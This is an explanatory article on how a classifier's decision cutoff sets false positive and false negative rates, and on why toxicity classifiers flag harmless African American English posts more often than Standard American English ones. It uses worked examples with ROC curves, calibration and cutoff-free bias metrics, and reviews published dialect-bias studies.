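# Classifier cutoffs as policy choices: how the decision threshold sets false positive rates across dialect groups

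## Scores, cutoffs and the two kinds of error

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories. Social media platforms use classifiers to find abusive posts, and email providers use them to find spam. Most classifiers give each item a numerical score rather than a plain yes or no. The score is higher the more the item looks like what the operator wants to find. A person or an organisation picks a cutoff, the score at or above which the system acts, for example by hiding a post or sending it to a human moderator. Engineers also call the cutoff a threshold, a confidence threshold or an operating point.

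The cutoff determines how many harmless posts the system flags by mistake and how many harmful ones it lets through. It can also affect whose harmless posts get flagged, because a classifier may score posts in one dialect of English higher than posts in another. The arithmetic is the same for any group and is easiest to learn on one group.

### From a score to a decision

Much of the research on dialect concerns toxicity classifiers. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a page from a Google-owned scoring service, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. A classifier built on that definition reads a comment and returns, for instance, 0.83. Nothing follows from the 0.83 until somebody adds a rule:

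flag the post if s ≥ t

where s is the score and t is the cutoff. The rule is separate from the model. Changing it means editing one number, with no retraining, and two websites can run the same model on the same comment and reach opposite decisions because one has set t at 0.7 and the other at 0.9.

Some products return both a score and a decision. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's free moderation model returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, recommends the overall flag for a first-pass decision and the category scores for finer work, such as choosing which items go to human reviewers. Developers who use only the overall flag are relying on a cutoff that someone else chose.

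### Four outcomes

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts in a day, 500 harmful and 9,500 harmless (these numbers are invented). Its classifier gives each post a score from 0 to 1, and the forum flags every post that scores 0.5 or above. Each post then falls into one of four cells.

| Cutoff 0.5 | Harmful posts (500) | Harmless posts (9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 true positives | 950 false positives |
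| Not flagged | 100 false negatives | 8,550 true negatives |

"Positive" means only that the system flagged the post. Three ratios from this table matter most, and they differ in what they divide by.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that the system flags, here 950 / 9,500, or 10%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful posts that it misses, here 100 / 500, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 400 / (400 + 950), or about 30%.

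People often confuse the share of harmless posts that are flagged with the share of flagged posts that are harmless. A moderator reviewing flagged posts finds that seven in ten are harmless, even though a harmless post has only a one-in-ten chance of being flagged. Both figures are correct because harmless posts far outnumber harmful ones.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide here. The forum's system gets 8,950 of 10,000 posts right, or 89.5%, but a system that flagged nothing would get 95% right. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make the same point in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. They describe a program that always predicts that a person will have no fatal traffic accident, which makes it nearly always right but useless.

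The error rates in the example are realistic. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. The small OpenAI model gpt-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones. Other models erred far more heavily in one direction. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

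All of these figures depend on earlier judgments, usually by human raters, about which posts are harmful. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) write in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that their measures assume reliable labels, and that this assumption is significant and fails in some uses. If raters wrongly mark a harmless post as harmful and the classifier flags it, the flag counts as correct in the table.

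### Raising the cutoff

Now the forum raises its cutoff to 0.8. The system flags 300 of the harmful posts and 190 of the harmless ones. FPR falls from 10% to 2%, FNR rises from 20% to 40%, and precision rises from about 30% to 61%. At the higher cutoff, the system flags 760 fewer harmless posts and misses 100 more harmful ones.

With the model and the posts held fixed, no change to the cutoff can reduce both kinds of error. Every post that scores at least 0.8 also scores at least 0.5, so raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 can remove posts from the flagged group but can't add any. The number of false positives therefore falls or stays the same, and so does FPR, because the number of harmless posts is fixed at 9,500. The number of missed harmful posts rises or stays the same, and so does FNR, because the number of harmful posts is also fixed.

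Raising the cutoff usually raises precision, but not always, because it can reduce both the number of correctly flagged posts and the total number flagged. If the highest-scoring post of the day is harmless, a cutoff just below its score flags only that post, so precision is zero.

### The ROC curve and AUC

Repeating the exercise at more cutoffs gives a menu of error rates for the forum's classifier.

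| Cutoff | False positives | FPR | Missed harmful posts | FNR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,850 | 30% | 40 | 8% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 10% | 100 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 190 | 2% | 200 | 40% | 61% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.2% | 375 | 75% | 87% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots every such pair. The horizontal axis is FPR, and the vertical axis is the true positive rate, the share of harmful posts caught (1 minus FNR). The cutoff of 0.8 is the point (0.02, 0.60). The curve begins at the bottom left, where the system flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Choosing a cutoff means choosing a point on the curve. To get a point above the curve, with fewer errors of both kinds, the forum needs a better model or better information about each post.

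Hu took each model's more probable answer, flag or do not flag, as its decision. With only two answers, this amounts to a cutoff of 0.5 on the model's own probability. Some of the large gap between Llama and OLMo may come from where 0.5 falls on each model's scale, and some from how well each model distinguishes harmful items from harmless ones. The two error rates alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

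AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the scores separate harmful posts from harmless ones, without reference to any cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful posts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless posts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each harmful post with each harmless one gives six pairs. The harmful post scores higher in all but one of them (0.6 against 0.7), so AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5. An AUC of 1 means that some cutoff separates the two kinds of post perfectly, as Borkan and colleagues note, but the operator may not have found it.

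Joining the forum's points with straight lines gives an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.91, but nearly three quarters of that area lies over false positive rates above 30%, where no forum would want to operate. A model can therefore have a high AUC and still perform badly at the low false positive rates where its operator uses it.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines guard models, which screen what people type into an AI system and what comes out of it. In one model that reasons in text before giving its verdict, 99.8% of the scores were at zero or one, so an operator has almost no way to make the system slightly stricter or looser by moving the cutoff. When the researchers capped its false positive rate at 1%, the model kept about a tenth of its recall (the true positive rate).

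### Base rates and calibration

The base rate is the share of all posts that are harmful, 5% in the example. FPR and FNR do not involve it, since each looks at only one column of the four-cell table. Precision depends on it heavily. Writing π for the base rate:

precision = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR]

At a cutoff of 0.8, the FPR is 2% and the FNR is 40%, but precision also depends on the share of posts that are harmful. It is 97% if half of all posts are harmful, 61% at the forum's 5%, and 23% at 1%. Test sets often have equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision on a site where harm is rare. With Hu's error rates for gpt-5.4-mini, the formula gives a precision of 89% on the balanced test set and about 30% on the forum.

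A score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequency. For example, if a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the posts that score 0.8 are harmful. At least 80% of posts scoring 0.8 or higher would then be harmful, but for the forum's classifier the figure is only 61%, so its scores are not calibrated.

Many classifiers' scores are not calibrated. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Perspective's scores, which Google's engineers normalised against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, correspond to no real-world quantity. Even scores that were perfectly calibrated on a balanced set would be wrong on a forum with 19 harmless posts for every harmful one. On the balanced set, 80 of every 100 posts that score 0.8 are harmful and 20 are harmless. If each kind of post scores as it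 did before, the forum would have 380 harmless posts at that score for every 80 harmful ones, so a score of 0.8 there would mean a 17% chance of harm.

A classifier can rank well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which compares several guard models, finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the best at classifying but that their confidence estimates are less reliable. Conversely, a classifier that gives every post on the forum a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, since 5% of them are harmful, but it cannot tell harmful posts from harmless ones.

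Engineers can often repair calibration after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, converts each score to log-odds, divides by a constant and converts back. Hu found all six general-purpose models in the study overconfident, and temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It changed none of their decisions at the cutoff of 0.5, because the method preserves the order of the scores and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Decisions at other cutoffs can change. With a constant of 3, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.79, so a site that kept its cutoff at 0.8 would stop flagging that post. The site would then be operating at a different point on the same ROC curve, perhaps without noticing.

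Even a well-calibrated score describes a group of posts rather than any single post. *Classification* warns against reading the score as an individual probability, and notes that a score can be calibrated for a whole population without being calibrated for each group within it.

### Dialect and African American English

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by people in a region or social group, with its own regular patterns of grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Everybody speaks at least one. Standard American English (SAE) is the variety taught in US schools. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe it as the dialect most common among white Americans and the one on which most language software mainly relies. African American English (AAE) is a variety created by Black Americans and spoken by many of them. Linguists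 disagree about whether AAE is a dialect or a separate language, and Harris and colleagues call it a dialect for simplicity.

AAE has rules that a speaker can break. One well-known feature is the zero copula, the absence of "is" or "are" where SAE requires it, as in "She at the library". In *Predicative noun phrases*, an entry in an online atlas of languages, the linguist Lisa Green lists "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher" as AAE sentences with the same meaning. The verb is optional in that sentence, but Green's examples keep it in "I'm happy" and "It's a dog".

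Another feature is habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly. "She at the library" means she is there now, whereas "She be at the library" means she is often there. A reader who takes "be" for a mistaken "is" misses this distinction, which requires an adverb in SAE. AAE also allows several negatives in a negative sentence. Harris and colleagues give the example "He dont want no teacher yelling at him", which means he does not want a teacher yelling at him.

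Many people hear such sentences as slang or bad English. APiCS's *African American English*, a survey chapter in the same atlas, suggests that the impression of slang comes partly from research in the 1960s and 1970s, which concentrated on adolescent boys in inner cities, although speakers of all ages use the variety. ORAAL, the University of Oregon's online resource on African American Language, rejects the label "bad English", arguing that all language varieties are systematic and none is more correct than another.

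Dialect matters to a classifier's operator because it often signals a writer's race when nothing else in the post does. The signal is imperfect. Many Black Americans write in SAE some or all of the time, AAE varies by region and generation, and Harris and colleagues note that people who are not Black also imitate it online. Still, *Classification* explains that deleting a sensitive attribute such as race from the data seldom removes the information, because many features that each correlate slightly with the attribute can together predict it well. A toxicity classifier may never receive a field for race, but for some writers the words and grammar carry much of the same information.

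## Why one cutoff gives two groups different false positive rates

Words and grammar carry information about who is writing, so a toxicity classifier can give harmless AAE posts somewhat higher scores than harmless SAE posts. When the operator applies one cutoff to everybody, the gap in error rates depends on where that cutoff falls. The same model can produce nearly equal error rates at one cutoff and very unequal ones at another.

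### The upper tail of the scores

For a group g, the false positive rate at cutoff t is

FPR of g at t = (harmless posts from g with s ≥ t) / (all harmless posts from g)

By the earlier definition, a group's FPR is the share of its harmless posts that score at or above the cutoff t. The arrangement of scores below t doesn't affect it. If the classifier moved every harmless AAE post below the cutoff to the bottom of the scale, the group's average score would fall, perhaps by a lot, but its FPR would not change.

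Comparing average scores can therefore mislead. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of bias metrics for New York City's law on hiring algorithms, describes two groups of job candidates. One group's scores cluster around 30 and 70, and the other's cluster around 30 and 80. Metrics that compare the groups' means or medians are close to parity. The pass rates are also close to parity when the cutoff is below 50, but they diverge sharply when it is above 50.

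Suppose the scores of harmless posts follow a bell-shaped normal distribution in each dialect. The standard deviation is 1 for both, but the mean is 0 for SAE posts and 0.5 for AAE posts, written N(0,1) and N(0.5,1). These numbers are invented. The scores can also be any number instead of only 0 to 1, but the range doesn't matter here. The two curves overlap heavily, so a random harmless AAE post outscores a random harmless SAE post only 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the curves were identical.

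| Cutoff | FPR, SAE | FPR, AAE | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The AAE column is the SAE column moved down by one row. At any cutoff, harmless AAE posts have the same false positive rate that harmless SAE posts would have at a cutoff half a point lower, so the site's single rule is in effect stricter for AAE writers.

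### A smaller gap and a larger ratio

Suppose a platform raises its cutoff from 1 to 2.5. The gap between the dialects' false positive rates falls from 15.0 percentage points to 1.7, but the system goes from being 1.9 times as likely to flag a harmless AAE post as a harmless SAE post to being 3.7 times as likely. The platform could cite the first change to say the disparity has shrunk, and a critic could cite the second to say it has grown, and both would have calculated correctly.

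The difference between the two false positive rates is the better guide to how many posts are affected. With 10,000 harmless posts in each dialect, the system wrongly flags about 1,500 more AAE posts than SAE posts at a cutoff of 1, and about 165 more at 2.5. The ratio determines what share of the wrongly flagged posts are AAE, which is 66% at the lower cutoff and 79% at the higher one. Raising the cutoff would leave a moderator with far fewer appeals to handle, but a larger share of them would come from AAE writers.

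(The difference doesn't shrink at every step. It peaks at a cutoff of 0.25, halfway between the two means, and below that point a higher cutoff widens it. But a system with a cutoff of 0.25 would flag 40% of harmless SAE posts and 60% of harmless AAE posts, so few operators would go near it.)

The same thing happens wherever two groups with different score distributions face the same cutoff. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) describes a test that 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. Lowering the pass mark cuts the failure rates to 5% and 13%. The gap falls from 17 points to 8, but the ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, while the ratio of pass rates moves closer to equality, from 1.27 to 1.09. Scanlan, a lawyer, complains that US regulators pressed mortgage lenders to reduce rejections and schools to reduce punishments in order to shrink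 the ratios of these rates between racial groups, when such reductions tend to increase those ratios.

Scanlan concludes that a change in either ratio gives little evidence of whether the forces behind a disparity have changed, and that an estimate of the distance between the two distributions would be more informative. In the dialect example, that distance stays at 0.5 because raising the cutoff didn't change how the platform's model scores dialects. That is a good reason not to credit the platform with a fairer model, but the error rates still matter because false positives affect writers whose harmless posts are removed, whatever the distance between the distributions.

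The ratio's growth also depends on the shape of the tails. *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* (2017) proves that Scanlan's pattern holds if the likelihood ratio moves steadily in one direction. Here the likelihood ratio is how much more common a given score is among harmless AAE posts than among harmless SAE posts. It rises from about 1.5 at a score of 1 to about 3.1 at a score of 2.5. The ratio of the two FPRs is the average of the likelihood ratio over the harmless SAE posts above the cutoff. Raising the cutoff removes the lowest values from the average, so the average rises.

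If the two groups' scores follow normal curves with different means but the same standard deviation, the ratio of their false positive rates grows as the cutoff rises. If the standard deviations also differ, the ratio doesn't grow across the whole range of cutoffs. With a Laplace distribution, whose tails thin out more slowly than a normal curve's, a half-point shift (at a scale of 1) gives a ratio of 1.65 at every cutoff above 0.5. With still heavier tails, the ratio can fall back towards 1. Real classifier scores often bunch near zero with a thin scatter above and may not follow any of these curves, so an operator would have to measure how the ratio changes with the cutoff.

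Other fields also have to choose a measure. The contents of a biometrics standard from ISO/IEC (2024) list a difference and a ratio as separate ways to compare two demographic groups. *Measuring health disparities* notes that absolute and relative disparities can move in opposite directions over time when a disease becomes more or less common in both populations. The simplest safeguard is to publish both groups' rates with the cutoff, because a reader can compute the difference and the ratio from the rates but can't recover the rates from either one alone.

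### Score shift and low separability

The example has so far used only harmless posts, but harmful posts matter too because two different faults in a model can produce the same FPR. Let the scores of harmful SAE posts follow N(2,1), and consider two possibilities for the scores of harmful AAE posts.

| At a cutoff of 1.5 | SAE | AAE with a score shift | AAE with low separability |
|---|---|---|---|
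| Harmless posts | N(0,1) | N(0.5,1) | N(0.5,1) |
| Harmful posts | N(2,1) | N(2.5,1) | N(1.5,1) |
| FPR | 6.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| FNR | 30.9% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| AUC within the group | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

In a pure score shift, the model adds half a point to the score of every AAE post, harmful or harmless, and ranks posts within AAE just as well as within SAE. With one cutoff for both groups, the system wrongly flags a larger share of harmless AAE posts. It also catches more of the abuse written in AAE, missing 15.9% of it compared with 30.9% for SAE. It isn't clear whether AAE speakers are worse off overall, because the shift also protects some of them if the abuse is aimed mainly at other AAE speakers.

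With low separability, the model is worse at telling harmful AAE posts from harmless ones, and both error rates are higher than for SAE. It flags 15.9% of the harmless AAE posts and misses half of the harmful ones.

An auditor who measured only FPR would get 15.9% in both cases and couldn't tell whether the model had a pure shift or low separability. Raising the cutoff for AAE posts by half a point would equalise both error rates under the pure shift, but no cutoff for AAE posts could do so under low separability.

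Under the pure shift, raising the cutoff from 1 to 2 narrows the FPR gap from 15.0 points to 4.4 but widens the FNR gap from 9.2 points to 19.1. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a threshold sweep, in which FPR disparity approached zero at high thresholds while FNR disparity approached one. Someone looking only at false positives would have judged the highest thresholds fairest.

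### When the gap changes direction

In the worked example, AAE has the higher FPR at every cutoff because a larger share of harmless AAE posts than of harmless SAE posts reaches any given score. Many individual SAE posts still outscore individual AAE posts.

Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) explain that one can match each member of the lower group with a different member of the higher group whose value is at least as large. If the scores of harmless texts in one dialect dominate those in the other, no cutoff gives the higher-scoring dialect the lower false positive rate. The plots in *How AI Fails* (2025) look like this, with AAE's false positive rate above SAE's at every cutoff except the extremes.

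Dominance can fail when the two groups' scores have different spreads. For example, scores for harmless AAE posts might still follow N(0.5, 1), while scores for harmless SAE posts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Cutoff | FPR, SAE (wider spread) | FPR, AAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| 2.5 | 4.8% | 2.3% |

AAE posts still have the higher average score. They also have the higher FPR at cutoffs below 1.5, but SAE posts have the higher FPR above 1.5 because their scores extend higher. Two sites using this model with cutoffs on opposite sides of 1.5 could each run an honest audit and reach opposite conclusions about which dialect it disadvantages.

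A third site, with its cutoff at exactly 1.5, would find no gap, even though the distributions differ. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) raises this objection to a popular fairness measure, the gap between the shares of each group that a system selects. That gap changes with the threshold and can be zero at one threshold even when the groups' score distributions differ.

Some apparent crossings are only noise. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) uses simulations to show that two ROC curves from a single population with no bias can cross by chance and leave a surprisingly large area between them. Chance can also distort FPR curves at high cutoffs, where few harmless posts score above the cutoff. In the original example, AAE's true FPR at a cutoff of 2.5 is 3.7 times SAE's. In a test on 200 harmless posts per dialect, the system would flag an average of between one and two SAE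 posts and between four and five AAE posts. In about one test in nine, it would flag at least as many SAE posts as AAE posts, and the disparity would seem to have vanished or reversed.

### Stretching or squeezing the scores

Engineers often rescale a model's scores, for instance to fit them between 0 and 1. If the rescaling treats every post alike and keeps the scores in order, with no new ties, it doesn't change which sets of posts a cutoff can flag. The logistic function, the usual formula for rescaling log-odds, converts a score of 1.5 to about 0.82. A site that moves its cutoff from 1.5 to the converted value flags the same posts as before, so its error rates for each dialect stay the same.

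*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) gives the general rule that the ROC curve and AUC depend only on the ranking of the scores, so no strictly increasing transformation affects them. *proxymate* (2026) gives a one-line proof for AUC. AUC is the probability that a harmful post outscores a harmless one, and such a transformation never changes which of the two scores higher. Rescaling therefore can't repair a model that ranks badly. The model would need retraining, new features or replacement.

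An operator can put a cutoff between any two posts unless their scores are tied. If an engineer rounds the scores to whole numbers, for example, posts at 1.6 and 2.4 become tied at 2.

Rescaling can still change the error rates if the operator leaves the cutoff where it was. If an engineer halves every score and the cutoff stays at 1.5, it is equivalent to a cutoff of 3 on the old scale. FPR falls from 6.7% to 0.1% for SAE and from 15.9% to 0.6% for AAE. The site has only become far more lenient, but someone reading a before-and-after report would conclude that the engineer had cut the dialect gap from 9.2 points to half a point, even though the ratio between the two rates has risen to 4.6. Temperature scaling carries the same risk. A transformation that differs by dialect instead amounts to giving each group its own cutoff.

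### Metrics that don't depend on a cutoff

A company that sells scores can't know which cutoffs its customers will choose. Borkan and colleagues faced this problem at Google's Jigsaw unit, where they tested their metrics on Perspective API. They argued that measuring bias at one cutoff can be misleading, because a different cutoff might drastically change the result. They proposed five metrics that compare scores without setting a cutoff. The distinction between a score shift and low separability comes from their catalogue of ways a group's scores can differ from everyone else's.

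Their groups were comments that mention an identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim", but the same arithmetic applies to dialects. They call the group under study the subgroup and the rest of the data the background. With AAE as the subgroup and SAE as the background, the worked example gives these values.

| Metric | Posts compared | Score shift | Low separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | harmful AAE and harmless AAE | 0.92 | 0.76 |
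| BPSN AUC | harmful SAE and harmless AAE | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| BNSP AUC | harmful AAE and harmless SAE | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Negative average equality gap | harmless AAE and harmless SAE | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Positive average equality gap | harmful AAE and harmful SAE | +0.14 | −0.14 |

Each AUC uses only the harmful and harmless posts named in its row. All three would be 0.92 if the model scored AAE exactly as it scores SAE. Subgroup AUC falls when the model separates harmful from harmless AAE posts poorly. A low BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") AUC means that harmless AAE posts often score higher than harmful SAE posts, so they are likely to become false positives at many cutoffs. A low BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") AUC means that harmful AAE posts often score lower than harmless SAE posts, so they are likely to become false negatives.

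The average equality gap (AEG) compares the scores of AAE and SAE posts that are either all harmless or all harmful. The negative AEG is the probability that a random harmless AAE post scores higher than a random harmless SAE post, minus one half. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and is zero when neither group tends to score higher. The positive AEG is the same measure for harmful posts. The two AEGs have the same sign under a pure shift but opposite signs under low separability, where harmless AAE posts score too high and harmful ones too low.

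An early version of Perspective's toxicity model shows why one metric isn't enough. Borkan and colleagues tested it on template sentences whose toxicity was clear whatever identity they mentioned. For sentences containing the word "homosexual", subgroup AUC was a nearly perfect 0.98, but BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. A later version, trained to reduce this bias, raised BPSN AUC to 0.91. Negative AEG only fell from 0.50 to 0.45. Harmless sentences with the word still scored well above other harmless sentences, though now usually below toxic ones.

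Looking only at accuracy within each group can hide a shift in other fields too. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a model on data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Within-group AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, which suggests that the model worked slightly better for Black defendants. But when the model compared a white defendant who did not reoffend with a Black defendant who did, it correctly ranked the white defendant as safer 81% of the time. With the races exchanged, it was right only 60% of the time.

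The same Jigsaw team had earlier proposed a single measure of bias called pinned AUC. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that it could overstate or understate bias when groups had different base rates, as they normally do in real data. In the team's own collection of 1.8 million comments, raters judged 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. The five later metrics avoid this problem because each one uses harmful and harmless posts from fixed groups and is unaffected by how many there are of each.

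The newer metrics can also mislead. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, note that a classifier producing random scores has a perfect negative AEG of zero. Subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC tend to rise with a model's overall accuracy, so an improvement in them doesn't necessarily mean less bias. In their experiments, the most accurate toxicity models did best on both AUCs but not on the negative AEG. Averaged over 13 identity groups, every model they trained gave a harmless comment from the group a higher score than another harmless comment about 68% of the time. The invented shift here is slightly smaller and gives 64%.

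### What an average over cutoffs leaves out

An operator has to run the system at one cutoff, but each of the five metrics is in effect an average over all cutoffs, and it gives little weight to the ones that matter most. The negative AEG weights each cutoff by how many of the subgroup's harmless posts score near it, and most harmless posts score low. Most operators would want a cutoff at which AAE's FPR is below 10%, but those cutoffs make up only a tenth of the total weight.

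In the example with the wider SAE spread, the negative AEG for AAE is +0.11, meaning that harmless AAE posts tend to score higher. At a cutoff of 2, however, the false positive rate is lower for AAE (6.7%) than for SAE (9.1%), so an operator can't tell from the negative AEG which group has the higher rate. Borkan and colleagues also describe a case that none of the five metrics detects. A subgroup's scores have the same averages as the background's but a wider spread, and harmful and harmless posts still don't overlap. A cutoff within the subgroup's longer tail would then flag some of its harmless posts and hardly any from the background.

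*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) explains why two groups with equal AUCs can still have different error rates at the same cutoff. For continuous ROC curves, equal areas imply only that the curves meet somewhere, which may be at a cutoff nobody would use. In the paper's example, a bank gives higher scores to applicants who are more likely to repay. The two groups have identical BNSP AUCs, meaning that creditworthy applicants from each are equally likely to outrank a bad borrower. Yet at a cutoff of 0.85, the bank turns away 30% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 60% in the other. The rates are equal only at a cutoff of 0.72, where about a quarter of bad borrowers would get a loan.

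The same thing has happened with a toxicity classifier. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a model on the Jigsaw comments twice, first in the ordinary way and then with extra weight on comments from small groups. For comments that mention white people, the second model had better summary metrics. BPSN AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88, and the average score of the harmless comments fell from 0.21 to 0.13. But the share of those harmless comments scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. Most of their scores had moved towards zero, which lowered the average, while a minority had moved almost to the top of the scale.

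After a change meant to reduce bias, a site that acts only on scores above 0.9 would have gone from wrongly flagging one in 200 harmless comments mentioning white people to flagging one in ten. The test set had only 276 comments mentioning white people, including the toxic ones, so the initial 0.5% is probably a single comment. But the rate also rose for harmless comments mentioning Muslims, from 0.5% to 5.4%, and for those mentioning gay people, from zero to 6.4%.

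Cutoff-free metrics are still useful to a developer comparing two models, or a vendor whose customers will each pick their own cutoff, and they help distinguish a shift in scores from poor separability. Borkan and colleagues warn that different thresholds will not all give the same results, and they leave the choice of threshold to further work. For an operator who hasn't chosen a cutoff, a threshold sweep, as *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) calls it, is more useful because it measures the disparity at each cutoff across the whole operating range. Once the operator has chosen, the relevant figures are each group's FPR and FNR at that cutoff, measured on a test set with enough harmless posts in each dialect to fill the high-scoring tail.

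## What studies of dialect and toxicity classifiers have measured

Measuring a false positive rate for each dialect requires knowing which dialect each test post is written in and whether the post is harmful. Both are hard to establish for thousands of posts. Most studies of AAE have relied on a computer model's guess at the dialect. Several also had no labels for harm, so they could measure only how often a classifier flags posts in each dialect.

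A flag rate combines correct flags with mistaken ones. For a group with base rate π,

flag rate = π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR

If a larger share of one group's posts is harmful, a working classifier will flag that group more often even when its error rates are the same for every group. A gap in flag rates is therefore evidence about false positives only when combined with an assumption about what share of each group's posts is harmful.

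### Two studies from 2019

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train toxicity classifiers. Paid online workers had labeled the 25,000 tweets in the first collection, from 2017, as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Other workers had labeled the 100,000 tweets in the second, from 2018, as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

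The team inferred dialect with a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with location data. The model combines the tweets with census figures on race to learn which words are associated with which group, and estimates how likely a tweet is to be in AAE or in "white-aligned" English, which stands in for SAE here.

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets they had held back.

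| Training data | Classifier's mistake | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 collection | "Offensive" for a tweet with another label | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2018 collection | "Abusive" for a tweet with another label | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2017 collection | "Neither" for an offensive or hateful tweet | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The top two rows only approximate false positive rates. For example, if the workers labeled a tweet hate speech and the classifier labeled it merely offensive, the top row counts that as an error, although a platform would want the tweet flagged. The bottom row is an actual false negative rate, and it is lower for AAE. When a classifier wrongly flags more tweets in one dialect and also misses less of the abuse in it, the pattern looks like score shift.

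Accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the classifier trained on the 2017 collection correctly labeled 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. For accuracy on AAE tweets to be that high despite the 46.3% in the table, the workers must have labeled nearly nine in ten of the AAE test tweets offensive. A classifier that labeled almost every AAE tweet offensive would therefore score well.

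The team also ran its classifiers on tweets with no harm labels. In a corpus of 56 million tweets, the classifier trained on the 2017 collection gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Among tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. These figures are similar to flag rates, and the researchers had to assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect. The survey comparison is still useful because it doesn't depend on the dialect model. Its smaller gap is to be expected, since many Black users write in SAE.

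Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five datasets, including the two above. They ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users who wrote mostly in AAE and 14.5 million by users who wrote mostly in white-aligned English, according to the same dialect model. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers put AAE tweets in a bad category more often. They then repeated the test on tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a", a form that Black speakers often use among themselves without hostility.

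| Training data and verdict | All tweets: AAE | All tweets: white-aligned | With the word: AAE | With the word: white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 57.8% | 64.5% |
| 2017, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 41.8% | 34.7% |
| 2018, hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| 2018, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 8.6% | 6.7% |

All of these are flag rates, because nobody had labelled the tweets for harm. But a difference in base rates is unlikely to explain the gap between dialects. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the makers of the 2018 collection that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. If the true figure is at most 3% in each dialect, the false positive rate in the "abusive" row is at least 15% for AAE and at most about 8% for white-aligned English. The two rates could be equal only if more than one AAE tweet in ten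 were abusive.

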